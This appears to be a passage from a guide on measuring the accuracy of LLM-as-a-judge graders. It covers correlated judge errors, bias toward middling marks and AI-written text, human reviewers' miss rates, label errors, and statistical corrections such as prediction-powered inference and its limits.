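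The models in the OpRaise study also avoided very high and very low marks. They typically marked an essay several points too low if people had given it 75, and several points too high if people had given it 50. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because an exceptionally high mark often reflects a generous first marker, and a second mark will tend to be closer to the average. But that can't explain why the overall spread of the models' marks was only 47% to 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and the university. Telling the models about the usual distribution of marks and warning them about the bias did not remove it.

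A grader's bias toward middling marks matters most when a team blocks outputs that score below a cutoff. Suppose a grader moves every mark 40% of the way toward 60. An essay that deserves 35 would get 45, and one that deserves 75 would get 69. The two would still be in the right order, but with a pass mark of 40, the weaker essay would pass when it should fail. A lower average error wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because most essays are near the middle, where this bias changes marks very little.

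Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool*, had GPT-4o score 28 clinical guidelines with a standard questionnaire that normally takes each trained appraiser an hour and a half. The model needed about three minutes, and its scores averaged 12.5 percentage points higher than the human appraisers'. It tended to score good guidelines higher than people did and weak ones lower, whereas the grader in the essay study pulled scores toward the middle.

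Individual scores also varied widely around the average. About 95% of the model's scores could be expected to fall between 31 points below the human score and 56 points above it. Subtracting 12.5 from every score would correct the average but leave individual scores up to 43 points too high or too low. The average excess was close to zero for clarity of presentation but 22 points for stakeholder involvement, which concerns whose views a guideline took into account. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model inferred things from the available text that human appraisers did not credit. The guidelines were all about monitoring drug levels in patients, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

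Running a grader again is a poor way to find errors like these. GPT-4o's four sets of guideline scores were fairly consistent. In the essay study, two of the models gave identical marks at least 98% of the time when they re-marked the same essays on different days. When a team repeatedly selects outputs that one grader scores highly, the outputs drift toward that grader's weak points.

### A second grader that makes the same mistakes

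A second grader would be very useful if it made different mistakes from the first. In the example batch, suppose the team adds a second grader that also catches 85% of faults, and reviewers read every output that either grader flags. If the two graders' errors were unrelated, the second would catch about 13 of the first one's 15 false passes. If it missed 12 of the 15, it would catch only three. If it also wrongly flagged 100 sound outputs that the first had passed, reviewers would spend about ten more hours to find those three faults.

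The evidence suggests that graders share many errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev and another decision model with three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, taken from seven public benchmarks with human labels. They then checked how the LLM judges had decided the cases behind Jev's 84 most confident wrong verdicts on rating scales. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on those cases.

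Some of that agreement would occur even if the errors were unrelated. Two generally harsh judges, for example, will often give the same low score. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and human label. The expected agreement based on those rates was 50.3%. With more expensive models from the same three companies as judges, the actual agreement was 94.8%, compared with an expected 52.0%.

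The human label may have been wrong in some of these cases. On the benchmarks with several raters per item, the raters had disagreed in 62 of the 72 cases. But the researchers also found shared errors where the raters had been unanimous. The LLM judges also repeated Jev's errors on rating scales more often than expected on all seven sets of outputs when the researchers examined all of those errors, not just the most confident ones.

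Combining judges helped little because their errors overlapped. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that accepted Jev's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used an LLM judge. Even with the best possible confidence threshold, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, although it often cost less. Taking the middle verdict of a panel was never significantly better than the best single judge either. Panels did better in an earlier study that Genovese and colleagues describe. On one set of factual questions, a panel of smaller models agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did (a kappa of 0.91 compared with 0.84). The study's researchers did not know whether panels would do as well on mathematics or reasoning.

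The OpRaise researchers chose models from three companies to reduce the risk of shared errors. The models still agreed much more closely with one another than with the human markers, and averaging their marks did not remove the bias toward the middle. A human second opinion may be more useful. The team suggests that a human review an assignment again when the AI and human marks differ widely (University of Cambridge, 2026).

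Automated graders may also share a standard that differs from the human one. On a set of essays by English learners, human raters put 36% of their scores in the top two levels of the scale, while Jev and the three LLM judges each put no more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch think the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, adding judges that read the same criteria would not help, but giving the judges example essays for each level might.

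### Preference for AI-written work

Graders can also be biased toward writing that resembles their own. Genovese and colleagues describe an evaluation method based on GPT-4 that scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when people preferred the human versions. A team that uses such a grader to compare an AI system's work with its staff's will overrate the AI.

There is less evidence that judges favor models from their own company. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) ranked judges by how well they agreed with a reference model, using first a GPT model and then a Claude model as the reference. The two rankings were almost identical, and a Gemini judge came first when GPT was the reference. But both references were language models, so this comparison could not detect a preference for AI-written text shared by all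 the models.

*Legal Research Bench*, which used human experts as the reference, also reports that judges didn't favor their own company's models, based on the finding that each judge agreed least with the experts on those models' answers. Low agreement alone doesn't show whether a judge was too generous or too harsh, so a team should count the grader's false passes separately for each model it evaluates. The team can also check for a general preference for AI-written work by mixing in human-written answers of known quality and seeing whether the grader scores them too low.

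## Errors that human reviewers miss

A grader's false passes are a loss only if human reviewers would have caught those faults. Suppose a reviewer who reads all 2,000 outputs in the example batch catches 80 of the 100 faulty ones, while the grader catches 85. The team's loss from switching to the grader depends on how much the reviewer's misses overlap with the grader's. The table shows the counts if the misses are unrelated, and if ten of the faults are so hard to see that both miss them.

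| Faulty outputs | Unrelated misses | Shared misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both catch | 68 | 75 |
| Only the grader catches | 17 | 10 |
| Only the person catches | 12 | 5 |
| Neither catches | 3 | 10 |

If the team blocks everything the grader flags, it stops 85 faults instead of 80. But if people make the final decision on flagged outputs, they may release some that are faulty. Reviewers who are no more careful than before would stop only 68 faults if their misses are unrelated to the grader's, or 75 if the misses overlap. They may do better, because 31% of the flagged outputs are faulty, compared with 5% of the whole batch, and people in visual search experiments miss far more targets when targets are rare.

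### How many errors people catch

In a 2008 experiment, 607 peer reviewers assessed papers about clinical trials without knowing that the papers contained deliberate errors, such as a flawed procedure for assigning patients at random. They found about 27% of the errors, according to the Polish news report *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* from Geekweek. In October 2026, Brian and colleagues extended the experiment to 15 language models. The weakest found 53% of the errors and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%.

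The 2008 papers could have been in the models' training data, so the researchers added trials from 2026 with the same 14 types of error, according to the Russian news report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026). Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in the 2026 trials, so memorization probably doesn't explain its result. Two other Claude models scored the reviews against a fixed list of errors. This is much easier than deciding what is wrong with a paper, so the judges' own tendency to miss errors should matter less.

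The 27% probably understates how well people can find faults when that is their whole task. A peer reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to list the rest. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the bioinformatics researcher Heng Li objects that this experiment has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences. The experiment is closer to checking AI outputs for known kinds of fault. However, a catch rate alone doesn't show how many sound passages a reviewer also criticized.

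Legal document review offers evidence from more realistic material. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other's requests, and reviewers traditionally find these by reading the whole collection. The 2009 Text Retrieval Conference simulated this with a mock lawsuit and real emails from the energy company Enron. Law students and professional reviewers read samples of the documents for each request, and a senior lawyer settled disputed verdicts. Across five requests, manual review of the whole collection would have caught an estimated 59% of the relevant documents on average, with estimates for individual requests ranging from 25% to 80%.

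Two teams that combined software with human reading found 77% of the relevant documents on average. In one of them, from the University of Waterloo, people searched for relevant documents and judged them, and software used their verdicts to choose what they should read next. The difference between the assisted teams' average and that of manual review could be due to chance, but about 85% of the documents the assisted teams selected were relevant, compared with 32% for manual review. People on the assisted teams read only about 2% of the collection.

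Human reviewers mostly missed documents that were clearly relevant. Researchers examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected and the assisted teams had found. They judged 65% relevant on any reasonable reading, 31% relevant once the reviewer applied the written guidelines, and only 4% debatable. For a request about destroying documents, one reviewer had rejected an email whose sender planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. Clearer guidelines might have prevented the misses in the 31% group, but not those caused by inattention.

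The choice of teams favored the software, because the researchers picked the two of 11 most likely to beat manual review. One of the researchers had also worked on the Waterloo entry. However, the samples that people read contained a larger share of relevant documents than the full collection, so their catch rate might have been lower if they had read everything. The result is stronger evidence for people working with software than for an automated grader working alone.

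### Similar counts, different errors

Two readers can report about the same number of errors but disagree about where they are. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), crowd workers marked errors in short AI-written hotel descriptions by comparing them with the longer texts they were based on. Two workers read each description, producing one set of 320 marks and another of 315. Only about a third of the marks in each set overlapped with any in the other. Google's Gemma 3 made 178 marks, and GPT-4o made 556.

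When experts at the hotel search company trivago checked 60 of the human marks, they found no actual error in 32, so Gemma's lower count doesn't show that it missed almost half of the errors. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long text marked it as unsupported. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, one of which added a view of the Hudson River to a description of a hotel in Dubai. The lower count also doesn't show that Gemma was more accurate, because its marks overlapped with the human ones even less than the two human sets did with each other.

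Experts also differ in which criticisms they raise. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. On average, one human reviewer raised only 26% of the criticisms that another raised. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and three AI reviewers together raised 46%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct.

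Reviewers choose what to mention, so a criticism that one of them left out isn't necessarily an error they missed. Still, the low overlap is a reason not to treat one expert's list as complete. The AI reviewers, all from models about a year old, were correct in 82% to 86% of their criticisms, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important.

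### Whether AI reviews are better than expert reviews

King and Worthington (2026) make a stronger claim for AI in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They collected 134 expert reviews of 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to give authors detailed feedback. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a custom prompt and web search.

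In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human review in every pair, regardless of the order in which it saw them. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs without knowing that AI had written any of the reviews, and they favored the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

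Li objects to both kinds of judge, arguing that a language model may prefer another model's review because their reasoning is similar, and that editors can't assess a review's scientific depth unless they have read the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) gives some support to the concern about similar models, finding that AI reviews of conference papers were less varied than human ones. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that a language model drew up the areas in which the reviews were compared, that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects, and that few of the papers were qualitative.

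King and Worthington chose a judge model from a different company than the reviewer model. They also rewrote the human reviews in an AI style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that in a later check, GPT-5.5 received the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. These checks make it less likely that style or missing context explains the preference, but they can't rule out that both models favor the same criticisms and miss the same flaws. The editors' judgments are better evidence on that point, but they cover only ten pairs.

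Authors know their papers well, but they may favor reviews that require less work from them. The studies Li cites give mixed results on whether authors prefer AI or human reviews. In one, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. At the AI conference AAAI-26, where about 23,000 papers received an AI review, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but complained of the AI reviews' nitpicking, wordiness and weak judgment of the big picture. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not find AI reviews better, which seems too strong given the AAAI result.

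The judges had no list of the flaws in each paper, which is a larger problem for a team that needs to catch faults. They could prefer an AI review because it was more thorough, even if it missed the one mistake that invalidated the paper's conclusion. The clinical trial experiment used more artificial material, but it is better evidence about missed faults because it had a list of known errors.

### Estimating the errors nobody reported

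A team without planted errors can use two readers' overlap to estimate how many errors neither of them found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. For errors, the estimated total is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors that each reader found, and *m* is the number that both found. Suppose Ana finds 60 errors and Ben finds 50, with 40 found by both. Ben found 40 of Ana's 60, or two-thirds. If he also found two-thirds of all the errors, there are 75 in total. Together they found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different errors, so they both missed about five. By the same reasoning, Ana found 40 of Ben's 50, so her estimated catch rate is 80%.

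This method works only if Ben is no more likely to find the errors Ana found than the ones she missed. That assumption fails when both reviewers miss the same kinds of error. Suppose there are another 25 errors that can be detected only by opening a source document, which neither Ana nor Ben opened. Ana would still have found 60 errors and Ben 50, with 40 found by both, so the estimate would still be 75. But there would actually be 100 errors, 30 of which neither reviewer found. Ana's catch rate would be 60% instead of 80%, and Ben's 50% instead of 67%.

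The estimate can be badly wrong even if every error can be found. For example, two readers might each have a 90% chance of catching each of 50 easy errors and a 10% chance of catching each of 50 hard ones. On average, each reader finds 50 errors, and they have 41 in common. The formula gives a total of about 61, which suggests that they missed only two, but they missed 41, nearly all of them hard. A large overlap may mean that both readers are good, or that both found mostly the easy errors.

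False alarms make the estimate too high, because readers are less likely to agree on errors that don't exist. The two sets of hotel marks, 320 and 315 with about a third in common, would imply more than 900 errors, but most of the human marks that experts checked were wrong. Someone therefore has to confirm the reported errors before the team applies the formula. The estimate will also be too high if the readers have different specialties, such as facts and tone.

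Two language models are a poor choice of readers for this purpose because their criticisms overlap more than those of two human reviewers. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another, and found that 21% of the pairs from two AI reviews made the same point, compared with 3% from two human reviews. Part of the difference comes from length, since longer lists produce a smaller share of matching pairs. Even two identical lists of nine different points would match in only one pair out of nine. The AI reviews were limited to five criticisms, while the human ones averaged almost nine. After a rough adjustment for length, the AI reviews still overlapped about three times as much as the human ones.

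A person and a grader may share fewer blind spots, but it is still safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. In the example batch with shared misses, the grader catches 85 faults, the person catches 80, and they have 75 in common. The formula gives a total of about 91. Together they found 90, so the team would conclude that about one fault was left, when there were actually ten.

### When the reference labels are wrong

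Faults that human reviewers miss also distort tests of the grader, because the reviewers' verdicts serve as the reference labels. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 of 100 faulty outputs and wrongly rejects nothing, so the labels show only 80 faults. If the grader catches 85% of faults and its misses are unrelated to the reviewer's, it flags 68 of those 80, and its measured catch rate is correct. But it also flags 17 of the 20 faults the reviewer missed, and the test wrongly counts these as false alarms.

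If the person and the grader miss ten of the same faults, the grader flags 75 of the 80 labeled faults and its measured catch rate rises to 94%, although its true rate is still 85%. Those ten faults appear in the results as sound outputs that the grader correctly passed.

Wrongly labeling sound outputs as faulty has the opposite effect, which can be much larger when faults are rare. Suppose the reviewer in the case with unrelated misses also rejects 2% of the 1,900 sound outputs, or 38. The reviewer has now labeled 118 outputs as faulty, but almost a third of them are sound. The grader flags the same 68 real faults and about four of the 38 sound outputs, so its measured catch rate falls to 61%. Even a perfect grader would score only 68% (80 of 118). A team that saw these results might spend weeks fixing the grader when the main problem was the labels.

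Mistakes on this scale are plausible. In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists disagreed in 14% of cases about whether a criticism was correct. In the legal exercise, about two-thirds of the documents that manual review would have selected were irrelevant, and on one request 95% were irrelevant. The maintainers in METR's study were similarly inconsistent about human-written code changes.

A third reader can correct many of these labels by settling the cases where the person and the grader disagree. In the example with unrelated misses and 38 wrong rejections, the third reader would have to reread about 250 outputs, which would take 25 hours. If the third reader judged them all correctly, they would change the labels of 17 faulty outputs that only the grader had caught and about 34 sound outputs that only the person had rejected. The grader's measured catch rate would rise from 61% to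 88%, much closer to the true 85%.

The third reader needs the criteria and any source material, and should reach a verdict before learning which earlier verdict came from the grader. Otherwise, a confident explanation from the grader could sway the result. A majority vote can't replace checking a disputed claim against its source, because a third reader with the same incomplete evidence may repeat the original mistake.

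Settling disagreements doesn't correct the shared misses. With ten shared misses and the same 38 wrong rejections, the measured catch rate after the third reading would be about 95%, ten points above the true rate. The legal exercise had the same weakness because the senior lawyer reviewed only verdicts that a participating team had appealed. Researchers later noticed a few mistakes that nobody had challenged.

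To find errors that both the person and the grader missed, someone has to reread outputs that both accepted. This is slow when such errors are rare. With ten errors among almost 1,700 accepted outputs, a random sample of 170 would contain about one. If the team suspects that a particular kind of error is being missed, such as errors in claims that a reader can check only in an appendix, it can learn more by planting 20 errors of that kind and counting how many the person and the grader each find.

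## Human labels needed to estimate a system's score

A team that only wants to score its system can subtract the grader's average error from the score the grader gives. In the example batch, the grader flagged 13.75% of outputs but 5% were faulty, so the error is 8.75 percentage points. To measure this error, people have to label a random sample of outputs. The number they have to label depends on how well the grader's verdicts predict their own, and a high agreement rate doesn't reliably show that the grader predicts them well.

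### Correcting the grader's average

The standard method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, apply it to the evaluation of language models. The grader scores every output and people label a random subset. The calculation then has two steps:

1. Average the grader's verdicts on the outputs that people did not label.
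2. Add the average difference between the human label and the grader's verdict on the outputs that people did label.

PPI estimate = *g*ᵤ + (*y* − *g*ₗ)

If a faulty output counts as 1 and a sound one as 0, *g*ᵤ is the share of unlabeled outputs that the grader flags, *g*ₗ is the share of labeled outputs it flags, and *y* is the share of labeled outputs that people find faulty. Because the labeled outputs are a random subset, the grader's average error on them should match its average error on the rest, apart from chance. The estimate is therefore right on average, however biased the grader is.

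An estimate from prediction-powered inference (PPI) can be right on average and still be imprecise. Suppose 5% of 2,000 outputs are faulty, and people label 200 of them and find 13 faulty (6.5%). The grader flags 34 of the same 200 (17.0%) and 241 of the other 1,800 (13.4%). PPI corrects the 13.4% by the difference between the human and grader rates on the labeled outputs, which gives 13.4% + (6.5% − 17.0%) = 2.9%. This is further from the true 5% than the 6.5% from human labels alone.

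The sample contained too many flagged outputs, a sign that it also contained too many faulty ones. The formula corrects for this too strongly because it treats every extra flag as an extra fault, when only 31% of the grader's flags are right. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the correction by a weight, λ:

Tuned estimate = *y* + λ(*g*ᵤ − *g*ₗ)

With λ = 1 this is the original PPI formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. The most precise estimate comes from

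λ = Cov(human, grader) ÷ [(1 + *n* ÷ *U*) × Var(grader)]

where *n* is the number of labeled outputs, *U* is the number of unlabeled ones, Cov is the covariance between human and grader verdicts, and Var is the variance of the grader's verdicts. In the example λ is 0.27, and the tuned estimate is 6.5% + 0.27 × (13.4% − 17.0%) = 5.5%.

Over many samples of 200, the human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 3.0 percentage points. The tuned version of PPI would reduce this to 2.7 points, but the original formula would increase it to 4.6, making the estimate less precise than one made without the grader.

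Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for yes-or-no verdicts the tuned version is as precise as any method of this kind can be in large samples. On a rating scale, one weight may not be enough, because people might see little difference between outputs the grader scores 1 and 2 but a large difference between those it scores 2 and 3. In simulations of this, Chen and colleagues got narrower margins of error by estimating the average human score separately for each score the grader gave.

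### Correcting from known error rates

An older method comes from medical testing, where researchers use imperfect tests to estimate how common a disease is. The share of outputs that a grader flags is made up of the faults it catches and its false alarms:

flagged share = catch rate × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

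In the example this is (13.75% − 10%) ÷ (85% − 10%), or exactly 5%.

In practice, a team has to estimate the catch rate and the false alarm rate from labels. If it estimated the false alarm rate at 12% instead of 10%, the estimated error rate would fall to 2.4%. At 14%, the estimated error rate would be negative. With 200 random labels, the margin of error would be about 6 points, twice the margin from using the human labels alone. Uncertainty about the false alarm rate causes about 80% of the variance, so a team that only wants a score gains more from measuring the false alarm rate well than from measuring the catch rate well.

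Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the error-rate method is always less precise than even the original PPI formula, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For each of three pairs of models, they used only 10% of the human votes and had an LLM judge decide every comparison. Their 90% intervals for one model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the error-rate method, 35 to 44 with the original PPI, and 27 to 30 with PPI++ and similar methods. Each estimate used only 41 to 49 human votes, but a textbook calculation from those votes alone gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful on this task, even with the best correction.

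The error-rate method has the advantage that it still works when the labels come from a batch with a different share of faulty outputs, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose the example team reuses its old labels for a new release in which 10% of outputs are faulty. The grader now flags 17.5%. The error-rate formula gives (17.5% − 10%) ÷ 75%, or 10%, which is correct. The original PPI formula subtracts the old gap of 8.75 points and gives 8.75%. The tuned version gives about 6% because it relies most on the old labels.

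This advantage depends on the grader's catch rate and false alarm rate staying the same, and they may change if the new release fails in new ways. Labeling a fresh random sample from each release is safer, and PPI++ is then the better choice. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a variant that builds the two rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and can let them differ between groups of outputs.

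Lee and colleagues also work out when their method beats using the same number of human labels without a judge. If the judge can grade unlimited outputs and is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it must be right at least 85% of the time when the system succeeds about half the time, and more often otherwise. By the same formula, a system with 5% faulty outputs needs a judge that is right about 96% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

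### Effective sample size

The value of a grader in PPI++ depends on the squared correlation, ρ², between its verdicts and the human labels. If people label *n* of *N* outputs, the effective sample size is

*n* ÷ [1 − ρ²(1 − *n* ÷ *N*)]

The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the grader. It equals *n* when ρ² is 0, because the grader adds no precision, and *N* when ρ² is 1, as if people had labeled every output.

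In the example batch, ρ² is about 0.225, so 200 human labels are equivalent to 200 ÷ (1 − 0.225 × 0.9), or about 251. Automatically grading more outputs would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would raise this only to about 258.

The table compares the example grader with three others. The grader in the second row flags 100 outputs at random, and the one in the third catches every fault but also flags 100 sound outputs. The last row applies the error rates of the legal judge that Chae and colleagues tested to a batch in which 28% of answers are wrong, as in their study.

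| Grader | Agreement with people | ρ² | 200 labels of 2,000 act like |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Example grader | 89.75% | 0.23 | 251 |
| Flags 100 outputs at random | 90.5% | 0 | 200 |
| Catches all 100 faults, with 100 false alarms | 95% | 0.47 | 349 |
| Legal judge, 28% of answers wrong | 88.3% | 0.57 | 413 |

The random grader has higher agreement than the example grader and flags the right number of outputs, but its flags are unrelated to the real faults. The legal judge has the lowest agreement of the four and saves the most labels. It makes about as many mistakes as the example grader, but the outputs it grades contain far more real faults, so its verdicts correlate more strongly with them.

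For the example team, the grader adds the equivalent of 51 human labels, which would take about five hours to produce, but its upkeep takes 12 hours per release. If the team only wanted a score, it would be better off dropping the grader and labeling 51 more outputs by hand. If it already runs the grader to catch faults, the extra precision requires no additional work.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to find how good a judge must be to be worth using. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4. At that level, each human label was worth about 1.5 labels used without a judge on average, and at least 1.36 in every condition. At 0.6, each was worth about 2.3. Arawjo advises dropping the judge below 0.2, because the gain was only 6% in the worst condition near that level. The paper accompanies evalstats, a free Python package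 that applies PPI corrections to common statistical tests.

The ρ² threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and the threshold of 0.2 to about 0.43. The example grader, with a ρ² of 0.23 and a kappa of 0.41, is about where Arawjo would give up on it. These thresholds are rules of thumb, since a 1.5-fold gain matters much more when each label takes an hour of a physician's time than when it takes two minutes of a student's. With 30 labels and 300 graded outputs, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of only about 17 labels.

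### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge cannot save a large share of human labels when it grades a new model that is better than the judge, which is when developers most want the saving. If the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the system gets its outputs right, ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the true labels, cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, no matter how many outputs it grades.

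The third automated grader in the table shows why. The system makes 100 mistakes in 2,000 outputs, and the grader also makes 100. The grader catches every fault, which is the best it can do with 100 mistakes, but half of its 200 flags are false alarms. Its ρ² is 0.47, just under the limit. If it instead missed 50 faults and raised 50 false alarms, ρ² would be only 0.22.

A judge can exceed the factor of two only by making fewer mistakes than the system it grades. More generally, a judge that makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system can multiply the value of each label by at most 2 ÷ ε. To make one label worth four labels used without a judge, the example grader would have to cut its mistakes from 205 to 50 or fewer. Exceeding the factor of two gets harder as the system improves. If the next release had only 20 faulty outputs in 2,000, a grader that made 50 mistakes would again be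 limited to a factor of two.

The proof assumes that verdicts are yes or no, that people label a uniform random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. It also treats the judge as a black box, so the estimate can't use anything about the outputs themselves. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for PPI when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict.

They also calculated the best possible gain on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key, and on MT-Bench they used GPT-4's verdicts instead of expert votes. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It came close to two for some models on MT-Bench but was often far lower on MMLU. The limit also held in most cases where the judge was somewhat better than the model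 it graded, although the theory does not require it to hold there.

When the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave a probability for each possible answer on MMLU, the gain rose a little for every model. The gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was five percentage points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge. The models are old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the system, so newer judges will avoid it only if they improve faster than the systems they grade.

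The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The legal judge was given the official answer, and it was right more often (88%) than the model it graded (72%). Its ρ² of 0.57 would make each human label worth up to 2.3 labels used without the judge. Reference answers, source documents and the ability to run code can all give a judge this kind of advantage. So can using an expensive model to grade a cheap one, which is useful because many products run on cheap models.

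### High agreement and false findings

A grader can agree well with people and still give an inaccurate average, yet many teams skip the correction when agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues show that if agreement is *r*, the grader's average can be wrong by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction, because all its mistakes may be in the same direction. The example grader disagrees with people on 10.25% of outputs, and its average is 8.75 points too high. This is close to the worst case because 190 of its 205 mistakes are false alarms.

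An automated grader could overrate one system and underrate another, so its ranking of the two is certain to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the grader's rate of agreement with human labels. At 90% agreement, that is 20 percentage points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so ranking them with certainty would require agreement above 99%.

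An automated judge can even rank systems in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers a set of true-or-false questions and marks a system correct when their answers match. If all the systems are better than the judge and are right wherever it is right, they differ only on the questions it gets wrong. Each correct answer to those questions counts as a mistake, so the best system gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues illustrated this by having GPT-4, which was right on 84% of MMLU questions, grade Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it with some mistakes corrected. When they used Llama 3 70B to grade ten real leading models, the ranking was badly wrong but not reversed.

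These are worst cases. If a grader is too lenient by the same amount toward every system, the ranking stays the same, as it largely did in NIST's comparison of 77 sets of search results. But a team can't tell from an agreement figure whether the leniency is the same for every system.

Arawjo simulated running ordinary statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores. A test at the usual threshold should report a difference between two equally good systems about 5% of the time, but with biased judges it did so much more often. On rating scales, the risk of a false finding peaked at a weighted kappa (an agreement measure that penalizes large disagreements more) of about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect" agreement, and returned to normal only above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false finding rate could still be about 37%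 at a kappa of 0.81.

A biased judge can produce more false findings when its scores agree more closely with human scores. Suppose a judge scores one system 0.1 points too high because its answers are longer. If the judge's scores are also noisy, the noise hides the difference. If the scores otherwise follow human scores closely, agreement is high and the test detects the 0.1 points as a clear difference. These false findings come from simulated judges with built-in biases, so their rates show what a biased judge can do but not how common such judges are. Unbiased judges produced false findings at the expected rate of 5%.

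Arawjo also found a real example in 860 essays by students learning English. The essays covered four topics, and trained raters had scored them all. The raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (*p* = 0.47). Six small language models then graded the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores. A researcher with only those 120 human scores might have considered the judges validated. Yet the judges' scores for all the essays differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002), mainly because the judges scored essays on one topic too high and those on another slightly too low.

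After a PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of human scores, and the corrected test gave a false finding in 5% of them. When a finding also required a significant difference between two particular topics, the rate was 3.7%, the same as with the 120 human scores alone. The correction therefore made the judges safe to use, and they added enough precision to make the 30 human scores per topic equivalent to about 47.

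Uncorrected scores from a judge can also hide a real improvement. In an invented example that Arawjo uses to demonstrate the package, new instructions make a system's feedback shorter and better, but the judge gives longer answers higher scores, so its scores show no difference between the old and new versions. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate puts the new one ahead by 1.43 points out of 25. The correction works even if nobody suspects a length bias, because it measures the judge's total error, whatever the cause.

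### Labels for the correction

The correction works only if the labeled outputs are a random sample of the ones being scored and the team did not use them to write or adjust the grader's prompt. If the team did use them, the correction will probably be too small. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system under comparison, and evalstats does not give a corrected result with fewer than 15, because PPI can do worse than the human labels alone when there are very few.

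Thirty labels are too few when faults are rare. With an error rate of 5%, a random sample of 30 contains no faulty outputs about one time in five. A grader that is right on 97% of outputs will also match people on all 30 about 40% of the time, and the formula will then treat it as perfect. Arawjo suggests guarding against this by adding two imaginary outputs to each system's labeled set, one a false pass and the other a false alarm. This leaves the estimated bias at zero but widens the margin of error.

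### Comparing two systems

Developers often care more about whether one system beats another than about either system's score. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt PPI to this question using six datasets from an annual machine translation evaluation. For each text, they subtract the human score of one system's translation from that of the other's, do the same with an automatic grader's scores, and apply the tuned formula to these differences.

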